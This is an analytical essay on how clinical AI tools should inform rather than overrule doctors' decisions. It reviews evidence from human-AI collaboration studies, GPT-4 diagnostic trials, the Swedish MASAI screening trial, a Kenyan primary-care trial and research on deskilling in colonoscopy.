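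A more radical design gives no recommendation at all. Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for Complementarity*, worry that the mere presence of an explanation often increases trust. Their prototype for diagnosing thyroid disease lets the doctor choose which diagnoses to explore. It shows her which features matter, similar past cases, and how different test results would have changed the assessment. Because the software doesn't offer an answer, she can't accept one without thinking. Feedback from eight participants, including two clinicians, helped shape the design, but it can't show that doctors make fewer mistakes with the prototype.

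Cinà and colleagues recommend teaching users to interpret explanations properly. They compare explanations to p-values, which researchers often misread but haven't abandoned. A course could use cases like Jabbour's, in which the heat map highlights the bones and the right response is to ignore the model. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a method that hospitals could use to check whether doctors had learned to read explanations. For ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the contributions among the features, so that the reasons no longer made sense. Doctors who read the explanations carefully should find the shuffled ones less convincing than the real ones.

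## What does it mean for AI to take part in a decision without overruling the clinician?

A doctor who has learned to recognise a bad explanation can act on that judgement only if she still makes the decision. The participatory proposal would leave the decision with clinicians and also have them help build the AI. A hospital could do either without the other. It could buy software that no clinician helped build and let its doctors ignore it, or it could have doctors design software that overrules their colleagues.

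### Taking part in building the model

Banerji, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Clinicians must participate in the development of multimodal AI* for involving clinicians throughout development. Two of them also argued for models that reason in the concepts cancer teams use. Multimodal AI learns from several types of data, such as blood tests, scans and written notes. Developers usually combine these as though they had all arrived together, but a doctor collects them one at a time and uses each result to decide whether to order the next test.

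Two patients have lost weight. One has been exercising more, tells the doctor so and goes home. The other has anaemia, then a scan shows a suspicious mass, a biopsy shows lung cancer, and a genetic test helps identify a drug. Only the second patient has a full set of data. A database restricted to patients with full data will therefore contain many people with serious illnesses and few who lost weight by exercising.

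Banerji and colleagues divide development into six stages. These are some of the things a clinician could contribute at each:

| Stage | What a clinician could point out |
|---|---|
| Collecting data | Frail patients more often have their chest X-rays taken from front to back, so the angle is a clue to frailty |
| Labelling | Pathologists often disagree about a tumour's grade, and by one estimate half of clinical guidelines are out of date within 5.8 years |
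| Processing | A filter that deletes white areas suits tumour slides, but on liver slides it would delete the fat cells that show disease |
| Choosing a model | Some patients won't have had every test, because of the risk, the cost or their own wishes |
| Training and validation | Whether a drop in accuracy matters, and what probably caused it |
| Testing and deployment | Whether the tool fits into a busy day, and whether junior and senior doctors will use it differently |

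Validating a model takes clinicians as well as data scientists. Suppose a cancer model becomes less accurate two years after a hospital starts using it. A data scientist can detect the drop, but a clinician can judge whether it is serious enough to switch the model off, and she may know the cause. If the cause is a new treatment, the team needs records of patients who received it, whereas if it is a new guideline, the team can keep its old records and correct the labels. The clinician can also estimate how large a change to look for, which affects how many patients the team needs. Halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the number needed to detect it.

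Banerji and colleagues cite a systematic review in which 22% of studies involved clinicians throughout development and 82% involved them at deployment. The review covered only tools whose developers had sought clinicians' input, so the share for all medical AI is probably lower than 22%. Most of the involvement is through interviews and questionnaires. Banerji and colleagues want clinicians to be co-developers instead, and want developers to observe hospital team meetings.

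Banerji and colleagues make an argument without reporting an experiment. HACHI offers some support, because a team that included a paediatrician caught the model relying on "brain bleed". Their argument from trust is weaker. They say clinicians often have high confidence in tools that clinicians helped to develop, and the 14 heart surgery intensive care staff in Barry, Purdue and colleagues (2026), *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, also linked trust to co-design. But confidence helps patients only if the tool is reliable, and doctors may be slower to see faults in something their colleagues designed.

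### Five designs for one decision

Peter, an invented patient, is 76 and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can let blood clots form and cause a stroke. An anticoagulant would make clots less likely but bleeding more likely. A model, also invented, predicts the following for patients like him over the next year:

| | Stroke | Serious bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| No anticoagulant | 6% | 1% |
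| Anticoagulant | 2% | 3% |

Among 100 such patients, the drug would prevent four strokes and cause two serious bleeds, so the software favours it. Peter's doctor is against it. He has told her that he buys ibuprofen at the supermarket and takes it every day for his knees, which makes bleeding more likely, and his record doesn't mention it. The software could take part in her decision in at least five ways:

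| Design | What the doctor sees | What happens when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant data only | Peter's age, heart tracing, blood pressure and kidney tests on one screen | She never finds out, because the software gives no view |
| Effect of each option | The four percentages above | She sees that the figures favour the drug, and can ask how ibuprofen would change them |
| Second opinion | Nothing until she has recorded "no anticoagulant", then "start anticoagulant" | She has to keep or change a decision she has already written down |
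| Recommendation | "Start anticoagulant" as soon as she opens the record | She dismisses it, perhaps with a reason |
| Prepared order | A completed prescription that needs her signature | She deletes it or leaves it unsigned |

In all of these designs, Peter gets the drug only if his doctor agrees, so the AI never overrules her. The designs differ in how easily she can disagree and what she learns from doing so.

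If the screen shows only data and she is wrong about the ibuprofen, nothing on it will tell her.

Showing the effect of each option lets the clinician account for the missing fact, the patient's daily ibuprofen use. Suppose the model predicts serious bleeding in 2% of daily ibuprofen users without the anticoagulant and 7% with it. The anticoagulant still prevents four strokes per 100 patients but now causes five serious bleeds. The predictions now reflect what she knows about the patient, and she may notice a third option, stopping the ibuprofen. This design needs a model of treatment effects, which requires more assumptions than an ordinary risk model, but the ordinary model would give her only the 6% risk.

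If the clinician decides before seeing the AI's recommendation, the hospital can record both before either influences the other and later look for patterns in their disagreements. But asking for her decision first adds a step for every patient.

With the prepared order, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, because the clinician has to delete the prescription and write a different plan instead of just signing. Sending the prescription to the pharmacy at 5 p.m. unless she cancelled it would turn this design into overruling. If she was too busy to look, Peter could get a drug she had decided against. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) showed mock alerts to 11 intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Ten preferred a version they had to opt into over one they had to opt out of.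 The two versions also differed in their wording, so opting in may not fully explain the preference.

A doctor who is free to disagree with an AI tool may still face extra work and legal risk if she does. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a lump in the thyroid to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may receive unnecessary and harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify skipping the biopsy, and she may be liable if the lump turns out to be cancer. She might therefore order a biopsy she considers pointless, even though the AI has not overruled her.

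### What clinicians say they want

Darla and colleagues also surveyed 57 clinicians, and 54% of them called AI "helpful but supplementary". Three quarters would trust it for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would trust it for a critically ill one. In the interviews, clinicians wanted to be able to override a recommendation and to see the evidence behind it. Every survey respondent rated transparency as important, yet eight of the 11 interviewees preferred an alert that didn't mention AI, and some said they were tired of the term.

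Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina a mock-up that displayed each patient's risk of treatment failure. Several wanted to know what to do about the risk. One prescriber said they could see the danger from the patient's viral load and needed "something to intervene on". Another clinician would look at the explanation mainly when the model's prediction differed from their own view, which is when Peter's doctor would need one.

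This seems to conflict with the York research, in which clinicians preferred a tool that highlighted data to one that recommended a treatment. But clinicians may welcome a suggestion that a social worker look into a patient's housing even if they resent being told which drug to prescribe.

What clinicians want isn't always a good guide to design. One of the HIV clinicians said that if half of a patient's predicted risk came from a lack of transport, they would fix that first. Arranging transport might help, but the mock-up's explanations only listed feature contributions, which can't show that arranging transport would help the most. Both studies also used mock-ups, so they show what clinicians expect to want, which may change when alerts interrupt them many times a day.

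### Four arguments for leaving the decision with the clinician

*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes a commentary published that October in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* by Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some tasks, such as making diagnoses from written cases, but argue that choosing what to do next is different because it has no single correct answer. Their argument draws on the patient's circumstances and goals, on risk and on responsibility, each of which gives the clinician a somewhat different reason to make the decision.

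Peter's ibuprofen is a hypothetical example of a fact missing from the record, but the HIV clinicians gave real ones. They consider whether a patient is homeless, can afford the appointment or has lost their family's support. A model given only laboratory results can't take into account that someone without an address has nowhere to receive medicine by post. Peter's doctor could type in the ibuprofen, though, and the software might then give better advice than she would have given alone. Missing facts are therefore a stronger reason not to overrule the clinician when nobody thought to include a field for them.

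Even then, a doctor who knows an extra fact may give it the wrong weight. Suppose doctors reject 100 of an AI's diagnoses because of something not in the record. If later tests show that the doctors were right in 70 cases, their extra knowledge is helping. If they were right in only 30, the patients would have been better off with the AI's diagnoses. A hospital can make this count for diagnoses, but treatments are harder to compare because nobody sees how a patient would have done on the treatment they didn't get.

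A second argument appeals to the patient's values. In *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), physician-researchers describe a retired teacher whose AI symptom checker had favoured an invasive heart procedure. The patient most wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit the grandchildren, and medication with monitoring suited those goals better. The physicians say AI can calculate probabilities but can't determine what they mean to a particular person.

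Peter's case shows exactly where values come in. With the ibuprofen, the anticoagulant prevents four strokes and causes five serious bleeds per 100 patients. Let w be how many times worse Peter considers a stroke than a serious bleed. By this simple measure, the drug is worth taking if

4w > 5, or w > 1.25

If Peter nursed his wife after a stroke, he might put w at 3 and want the drug. Someone who dreads hospitals and sees the two as equally bad would refuse it. Neither data from other patients nor medical training can reveal Peter's w. His doctor has to ask him, and software could ask him too. The doctor may be better at it, particularly if he hasn't yet worked out what he thinks. Somebody must therefore consult the patient, but it doesn't follow that the clinician must decide.

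Parsons and Rodman argue that any plan means choosing which dangers a particular patient should accept. Trials and guidelines reflect the people who were studied, so good doctors often depart from them, and someone has to be responsible when they do. But Peter risks a stroke or a bleed, while his doctor risks a complaint or a lawsuit. If bearing the risk gives someone a right to decide, most of that right belongs to Peter.

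Parsons and Rodman consider ownership of the outcome the clinician's lasting role. They say that a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". A clinician who expects to see the patient again will also think about how to preserve the relationship if things go badly. This argument, unlike the one about missing facts, doesn't weaken as AI becomes more accurate or gets better records.

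It does depend on how people behave when they have something to lose. The endocrinologist has plenty to lose, which pushes her towards a biopsy she would otherwise skip. An emergency doctor like Ruth's may never see the patient again. Holding doctors responsible can also be unfair. Medical Economics reports a warning that doctors face a "no-win" situation when they bear full accountability for tools they may not understand. Christopher Myers, one of those who gave the warning, compares this to expecting pilots to design their aircraft while flying it.

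Parsons and Rodman partly answer this by adding that ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. By that standard, the doctor who clicks through forty orders without reading them owns those decisions only formally. The argument therefore supports designs that make her think, such as ones that show the effects of each option or ask for her own decision first. It gives much less support to having a human approve whatever the software has prepared.

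### What the medical associations say

The American College of Physicians represents internal medicine doctors, related specialists and medical students. ACP (2024) took the position that AI should complement clinicians' reasoning and decisions, not supplant them. An ethics paper followed in August 2026. According to ACP (2026), it asks doctors to use AI in ways that preserve their judgement and support their relationship with patients. RheumNow gives the paper's three guideposts as relationality, self-governance and competence. (ACP's own press release has "rationality" for the first, probably by mistake.)

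As epocrates summarises it, the paper accepts autonomous AI only in rare cases, for simple, low-risk decisions, and only if a clinician can always be brought in. The paper also treats the loss of doctors' skills as an ethical problem, because patients suffer when an automated system makes a mistake that the doctor can no longer catch. The participatory proposal has this problem too, because a doctor who has relied on recommendations for ten years may no longer be able to tell when she should override them, even if she still has the right to.

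The American Medical Association (AMA) took a similar position in June 2026, when its members adopted policies describing AI as an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. They were also concerned about AI outside the consulting room. If Peter's doctor prescribes the anticoagulant and his insurer's software denies coverage for it, the software has come close to overruling her, even though she never used it. The AMA opposes letting autonomous or semi-autonomous AI replace a doctor's review in such decisions, and wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic and data behind a refusal. Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities* reports that the AMA also wants physicians to be full partners in AI development, from design to clinical use.

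Later AMA documents leave more room for AI to take over tasks. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes a framework in which the stated aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today". On 13 October 2026, the AMA released guidance on AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* quotes the guidance's central principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". A hospital following the guidance would define what an agent may do and how much human oversight it needs, then review both as the evidence changes.

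The October guidance doesn't strictly contradict the June policy, since a hospital could conclude that no agent has yet earned any authority. But the June policy's "AI should assist" is a fixed rule, while under the guidance an agent's authority could grow with the evidence. The guidance also assigns responsibility according to each party's control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, so the developer or the hospital could bear some of the responsibility for a bad outcome. This addresses the complaint about a no-win situation better than making the doctor answer for everything.

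Doctors' associations have an interest in keeping decisions with doctors. Their positions show what the profession will accept, but not whether patients do better when doctors decide. TechTarget mentions a *JAMA* viewpoint that predicts AI alone will outperform both doctors and doctors using AI on cognitive tasks.

### Where the patient comes in

A rule that AI must not overrule the clinician protects her judgement even if she hasn't consulted the patient. She could refuse Peter the anticoagulant because she fears bleeds more than strokes, without asking which he fears more. The physicians writing in the Los Angeles Times estimate that about a quarter of American health spending involves decisions in which patients' preferences meaningfully affect the outcome, so this gap would be substantial.

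Taking the decision away from the doctor wouldn't fill this gap, because the software also lacks information about Peter's values unless someone has asked him. A better remedy is to build that step into the design. For example, the software could withhold its recommendation until someone had recorded how Peter feels about strokes and bleeds. It could also show the predicted effects to both Peter and his doctor, so that he could see where his preferences would change the answer.

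Another objection is that the patient, not the clinician, should make the final decision. Peter can refuse the anticoagulant whatever his doctor and the software recommend, but he can't normally make a doctor prescribe a drug she considers dangerous. He has the best claim to choose among the reasonable options between those limits. If he puts w at 3 and wants the drug, the proposal gives his doctor no good reason to refuse merely because the software also recommends it. The proposal makes most sense as a limit on what AI may do to a clinician's decision, not as permission for clinicians to overrule their patients.

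Patients may want clinicians, rather than themselves, to have the last word over AI. *Consumer Perspectives on Trust in and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (Duong, Plage and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 34 people in Queensland, Australia, who had recently received health care. Participants discussed four scenarios and rated their trust in AI and its perceived benefit on scales from 0 to 7. Average trust ranged from 4.4 to 5.1 and average perceived benefit from 5.1 to 6.0, so participants tended to rate AI's benefit higher than their trust in it. They wanted clinicians to control the AI and make the final clinical decisions, and one called the prospect of a computer diagnosing and prescribing "frightening".

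In short-term care, participants cared most about whether the system was quick and reliable, while in long-term care the relationship with the clinician and the support around it mattered more. The researchers recruited a small group, partly through consumer and advocacy networks, so the study identifies concerns that patients have but doesn't show how common those concerns are.

Participants did want a say in other matters. They wanted to know who would be responsible for a harmful error. One didn't want AI developers to collect their personal data without their agreement. Another said that people in rural and remote areas should be involved in designing an app meant for them. Similarly, the ACP's 2026 paper calls for including patients on the teams that make decisions about fairness and oversight, according to Psychiatric Times (2026).

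This last wish can conflict with what clinicians want. The HIV staff would like a model to include housing, money and family support, but a patient may not want the clinic's software to record that she sleeps in her car. In 2023, Joren and colleagues worked on models that let patients choose which personal information to provide. For that choice to be meaningful, a patient needs to know what she would gain by answering.

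Suppose a clinic's model identifies 60 of every 100 patients who will need extra help, or 80 if it knows their housing situation. A patient who learns this may decide to answer the question. If the answer raised the number only to 61, she would have a good reason to keep her housing private. She should also be able to change her mind at the next visit. The clinic would have to be careful with patients who decline, because people without stable housing may be more likely to leave the question blank. As with troponin, a model could learn to treat a blank as a clue, so declining to answer could reveal what the patient wanted to keep private.

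## Do clinicians working with AI do better than either alone?

People who want AI to advise clinicians usually expect the two together to decide better than either would alone. This is a stronger claim than saying that clinicians do better with AI than without it. If only the weaker claim is true, AI improves clinicians' decisions, but the AI would have done at least as well without them.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested both claims on 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Some of the participants were doctors, while others were students or people doing paid tasks online. The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted each result into a common measure, Hedges' g. Leaving out a small correction, it is

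g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.64 means a difference of 6.4 points.

| The pair compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when that was the human | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
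| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, then, people working with AI did better than people alone, but not better than whichever of the two was more accurate alone. The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better to begin with. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. The same researchers used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for identifying birds. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI, so together they did better than either alone.

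In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the participatory proposal recommends. Explanations made no significant difference, much as with the dermatologists. The results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to how well a particular doctor and AI would do together.

### How a pair can beat the doctor and lose to the AI

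Suppose a doctor and an AI each diagnose the same 100 patients, with these invented results:

| Who is right | Patients |
|---|---|
| Both | 70 |
| Only the AI | 20 |
| Only the doctor | 5 |
| Neither | 5 |

The AI alone is right about 90 patients and the doctor alone about 75. If the doctor always knew whether to trust the AI or herself, she would get 95 right. If she can't tell, and sides with the AI in half of the 25 cases where only one of them is right, she gets 82 or 83. That is better than she does alone but worse than the AI does alone, as in the pooled experiments.

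Let k be the share of her right answers that she keeps when the AI is wrong, and r the share of her wrong answers that she keeps when the AI is right. The pair's score is

70 + 5k + 20(1 − r)

This exceeds 90 only if k > 4r, which means she must be more than four times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. Even if she keeps every right answer, she must accept more than three quarters of the AI's corrections.

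If the two are swapped, the doctor is right about 90 patients and the AI about 75. If she keeps 95% of her right answers and half of her wrong ones when they disagree, the pair gets 91.5 right: the 70 that both get right, 19 of the 20 that only she gets right, and 2.5 of the 5 that only the AI gets right. Her stubbornness does little harm here because most of the answers she defends are right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference, which is that people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust themselves.

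### Physicians with a language model

Three randomised trials tested physicians' use of GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, on written cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 physicians who could use GPT-4 and their usual reference sources with 25 who had only the usual sources. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 92 physicians cases about what to do next, such as whether to biopsy a lump in the lung. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) changed how 70 clinicians and the AI worked together on diagnosis.

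| Task | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Deciding what to do next | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, redesigned | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |

These are scores on a marking scheme, not percentages of correct diagnoses. In the diagnosis trials, physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final answer and the next tests to order. The first row gives medians and the others give averages.

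In the first trial, physicians who used GPT-4 scored only two points higher than those who did not. The confidence interval ran from −4 to 8, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Goh and colleagues had refined their prompts before testing GPT-4 alone, and they suggest that the physicians may not have known how to prompt it well.

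*From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 12 clinicians observed working through cases. They mostly used language models to look up facts or confirm what they already thought, scanning the output for one confirming detail and then moving on. They engaged more deeply when the researchers presented the model as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note. The sample is too small to establish how common this is, but a physician who stops reading after one confirming detail won't notice most of the model's corrections.

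The physicians in the second trial gained 6.5 points from GPT-4 and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Goh and colleagues think consulting it may have made the physicians pause to think. They also warn that the marking scheme gave credit for right answers without penalising wrong ones. Language models write long answers, so physicians who borrowed from them could have scored higher just by writing more.

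Everett and colleagues used the same cases and marking scheme as the first trial. Their version of GPT-4 analysed each case, compared its diagnoses with the clinician's, listed where the two disagreed and criticised both. Twenty-seven clinicians saw its analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise. The 75% in the table is this second group's score before revising, so part of their gain may come from reconsidering the case. On the final diagnosis and next steps, revising raised the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

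When clinicians answered first, the AI unexpectedly seemed to copy them. The researchers compared 29 cases from each group and counted how often the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the clinician went first and in 3% when the AI did. If Ruth's doctor typed "heart failure" and the AI then proposed it too, she could mistake her own repeated answer for a second opinion. A hospital could prevent this by keeping her answer from the AI until it had produced its own.

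Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first also scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. That counts against making doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's, but only when the AI is usually right, as it was here.

Physicians with GPT-4 did not score higher than GPT-4 alone in any of the three trials. The last two trials could easily have missed a real difference, because they included so few runs of GPT-4 alone. The trials also favored the AI in one respect, because clinicians had already examined the patients, picked out the relevant findings and written them up. The AI therefore had all the information about each patient that the physicians had, whereas Peter's doctor knew about the ibuprofen and the software did not.

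Pooling the trials adds little certainty so far. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched up to June 2025 and found ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. Two measured comparable scores and together showed a gain of 4.9 percentage points (95% CI 0.7 to 9.1). But the prediction interval, the range expected for a similar new study, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Two other results on accuracy were even less informative, with a confidence interval from about a twelfth of the unassisted accuracy to 33 times as much. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians working with AI did not always beat it.

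*AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an October 2026 opinion piece by a hospital consultant in the Hindustan Times, reports similar results from a larger analysis of 52 studies. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the pairs beat both the clinician and the AI working alone. The piece doesn't name the analysis, so readers can't check which studies it included or how it combined them.

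### MIRA in a simulated hospital

MIRA, an AI agent from a team at Dresden University of Technology, collects much of the information about a case itself, whereas GPT-4 answered questions about cases that someone else had prepared. According to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), MIRA orders tests and prepares decisions about diagnosis and treatment inside a simulated hospital record system. Nature Asia reports that the team evaluated it on more than 500 real emergency department cases. MIRA could choose from over 85,000 options for ordering tests and other actions, and it questioned a second AI that played the patient.

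According to Hindustan Times, MIRA's diagnostic accuracy on 311 cases was 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for physicians. Google's AMIE, published at the same time, did about as well as 21 primary care physicians, and better in some respects, on 100 multi-visit scenarios. AMIE was judged partly on its choice of treatments and tests, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*.

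In these comparisons, AI and physicians worked separately, so the results can't show how well physicians would do with MIRA's help. The simulated patient also answered from histories in the clinical notes. If the original doctor never asked about ibuprofen, the notes would not contain an answer when MIRA asked, whereas a physician in a real emergency department could get one from the patient.

The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* notes that MIRA and AMIE run on base models that were already outdated when the papers appeared. GPT-4 is older still. Newer models would probably score higher alone, which would make it harder for the stronger claim to hold. Suppose the AI in the earlier example improves until it is right about 97 patients, while the doctor is still right about 75. If she alone is right about just one patient, the AI alone must be right about 23. To do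 better with the AI than it does alone, she would have to be more than 23 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one when they disagree. She could still improve on it if she had information that the AI lacked.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Trials with real patients are rare. A review summarised by France's Institut national du cancer found 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine from January 2022 to September 2025. Of those, 1,048 used real patient data, and only 19 of these were prospective randomised trials.

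AI that reads images has been in use for longer and has stronger evidence. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI rated each mammogram's risk, and most mammograms then went to one radiologist instead of two. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, gives these results:

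| | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include those that screening missed, was 0.88 times the rate with ordinary screening (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers could conclude that AI was not worse by more than a margin they had set in advance, but not that it was better.

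For every 100,000 women, screening with AI found 140 more cancers, but only about 21 fewer appeared before the next screening. Many of the rest may be cancers that the next screening would have caught, so those women could start treatment earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them would lead to unnecessary treatment (overdiagnosis). The higher sensitivity doesn't show how many of each there were. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all the cancers found, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) per 1,000 women, so a harmless cancer raises it as much as a dangerous one. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

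MASAI is good evidence that AI and radiologists together can find more cancers than two radiologists, with much less work. The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it can't test whether the combination also does better than AI by itself.

Sánchez suggests that AI helped these radiologists so much more than GPT-4 helped physicians with diagnosis because its output was easier to check. A radiologist can look at the spot the software has marked, while a physician checking a proposed diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. He calls this a hypothesis because no trial has tested it. It also applies only to things the AI flags, since a reader has no mark to check when the AI misses a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that he reviews, ten British radiology readers looked at 60 screening examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their typical sensitivity fell from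 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many such misses, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

### Primary care in Kenya

The largest test of a language model covered here took place in 16 clinics around Nairobi run by a company called Penda Health. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine and often no senior colleague to ask, provide much of the care. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 52 officers to use the clinics' record system with an AI assistant and 51 to use it without. The assistant used GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, to check the officers' notes in the background and showed a red alert for anything it classified as wrong or harmful.

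The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Among the 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without, but the difference was not significant.

Those two percentages make AI look slightly worse, but after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% CI 0.55 to 1.08). The likely reason is that the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where most patients saw an officer with AI, the raw figures would make AI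 look bad, just as severity made the antibiotic drip look bad. The confidence interval includes 1, so the result is also compatible with no effect. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the assistant was safe and that any benefit is probably modest.

### From a better answer to a better outcome

The Kenyan results suggest several reasons why better diagnoses did not clearly lead to better health. One is that the officers often didn't take the advice. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officers' response was justified in only 28.4%. The officers kept too many wrong answers, which means their r in the earlier formula was too high, and automation bias was evidently not the main problem.

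The improvement in the diagnoses may also have been smaller than it looked. The experts judged written notes, and the AI had suggested changes to those notes. An officer who added a missing detail after an alert would get a better rating even if the patient received the same care. Some measures of the care itself showed no significant difference between the groups, including the correct use of antibiotics and how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure.

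Also, a correct diagnosis helps only if treatment follows. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 23 of 132 started treatment in the group with AI and 36 of 153 in the group without. Officers judged about half of the adults they assessed to be at risk of diabetes, but tested only about 5% of those at risk. An assistant that checks notes can't fix this if the patient can't afford the test.

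Even when treatment does change, most patients in primary care recover either way. Suppose AI leads to a better diagnosis for 100 of 1,000 patients. The officer changes the treatment for 60 of them, and 45 take it. If 5% of those 45 would otherwise have got worse, and the new treatment prevents half of these failures, then about one patient in 1,000 avoids a treatment failure. The trial's estimate was larger, at five fewer failures per 1,000, but the range ran from 13 fewer to one more.

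Effects of this size are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need nearly 11,000 patients in each group, and more if patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. The Kenyan trial analysed about 4,700 in each.

Two weeks of follow-up may also be too short. Michigan Public (2026) quotes Njeri, a clinician who used the assistant, about a child she saw more recently. She says she would have missed his condition on any other day. After the AI's prompt, she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started medication. He may need surgery. If she had sent him home, he might have seemed no worse 14 days later, and a trial like this one would then have counted the visit as a success.

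### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the video as she works. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, which Sánchez reviews, this raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Neither trial measured whether fewer people developed cancer, and in the first the additional adenomas were mostly small.

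Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at what happened when doctors worked without the software after getting used to it. They studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI, and compared the colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after:

| | Colonoscopies without AI | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
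| After AI arrived | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). The obvious interpretation is that the doctors had come to rely on the software and missed adenomas they would once have found.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other explanations, though. Once a centre had AI, for instance, its doctors might have used it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving lower-risk patients for the colonoscopies without it. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk ones, with no change in skill. For the overall rate to fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the share of high-risk patients would have to drop from 42% to 12%. That is a large change, and the fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. A smaller change in the patients could still explain part of the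 fall, and so could the season or anything else that changed at the centres over those months. Comparing them with similar centres that had no AI during the same period would have helped separate these explanations.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They might have been just as able to recognise an adenoma but looked less carefully because they were used to waiting for a mark on the screen. A reminder could correct that quickly, whereas lost skill would take practice to rebuild. Three months is too short to show whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse.

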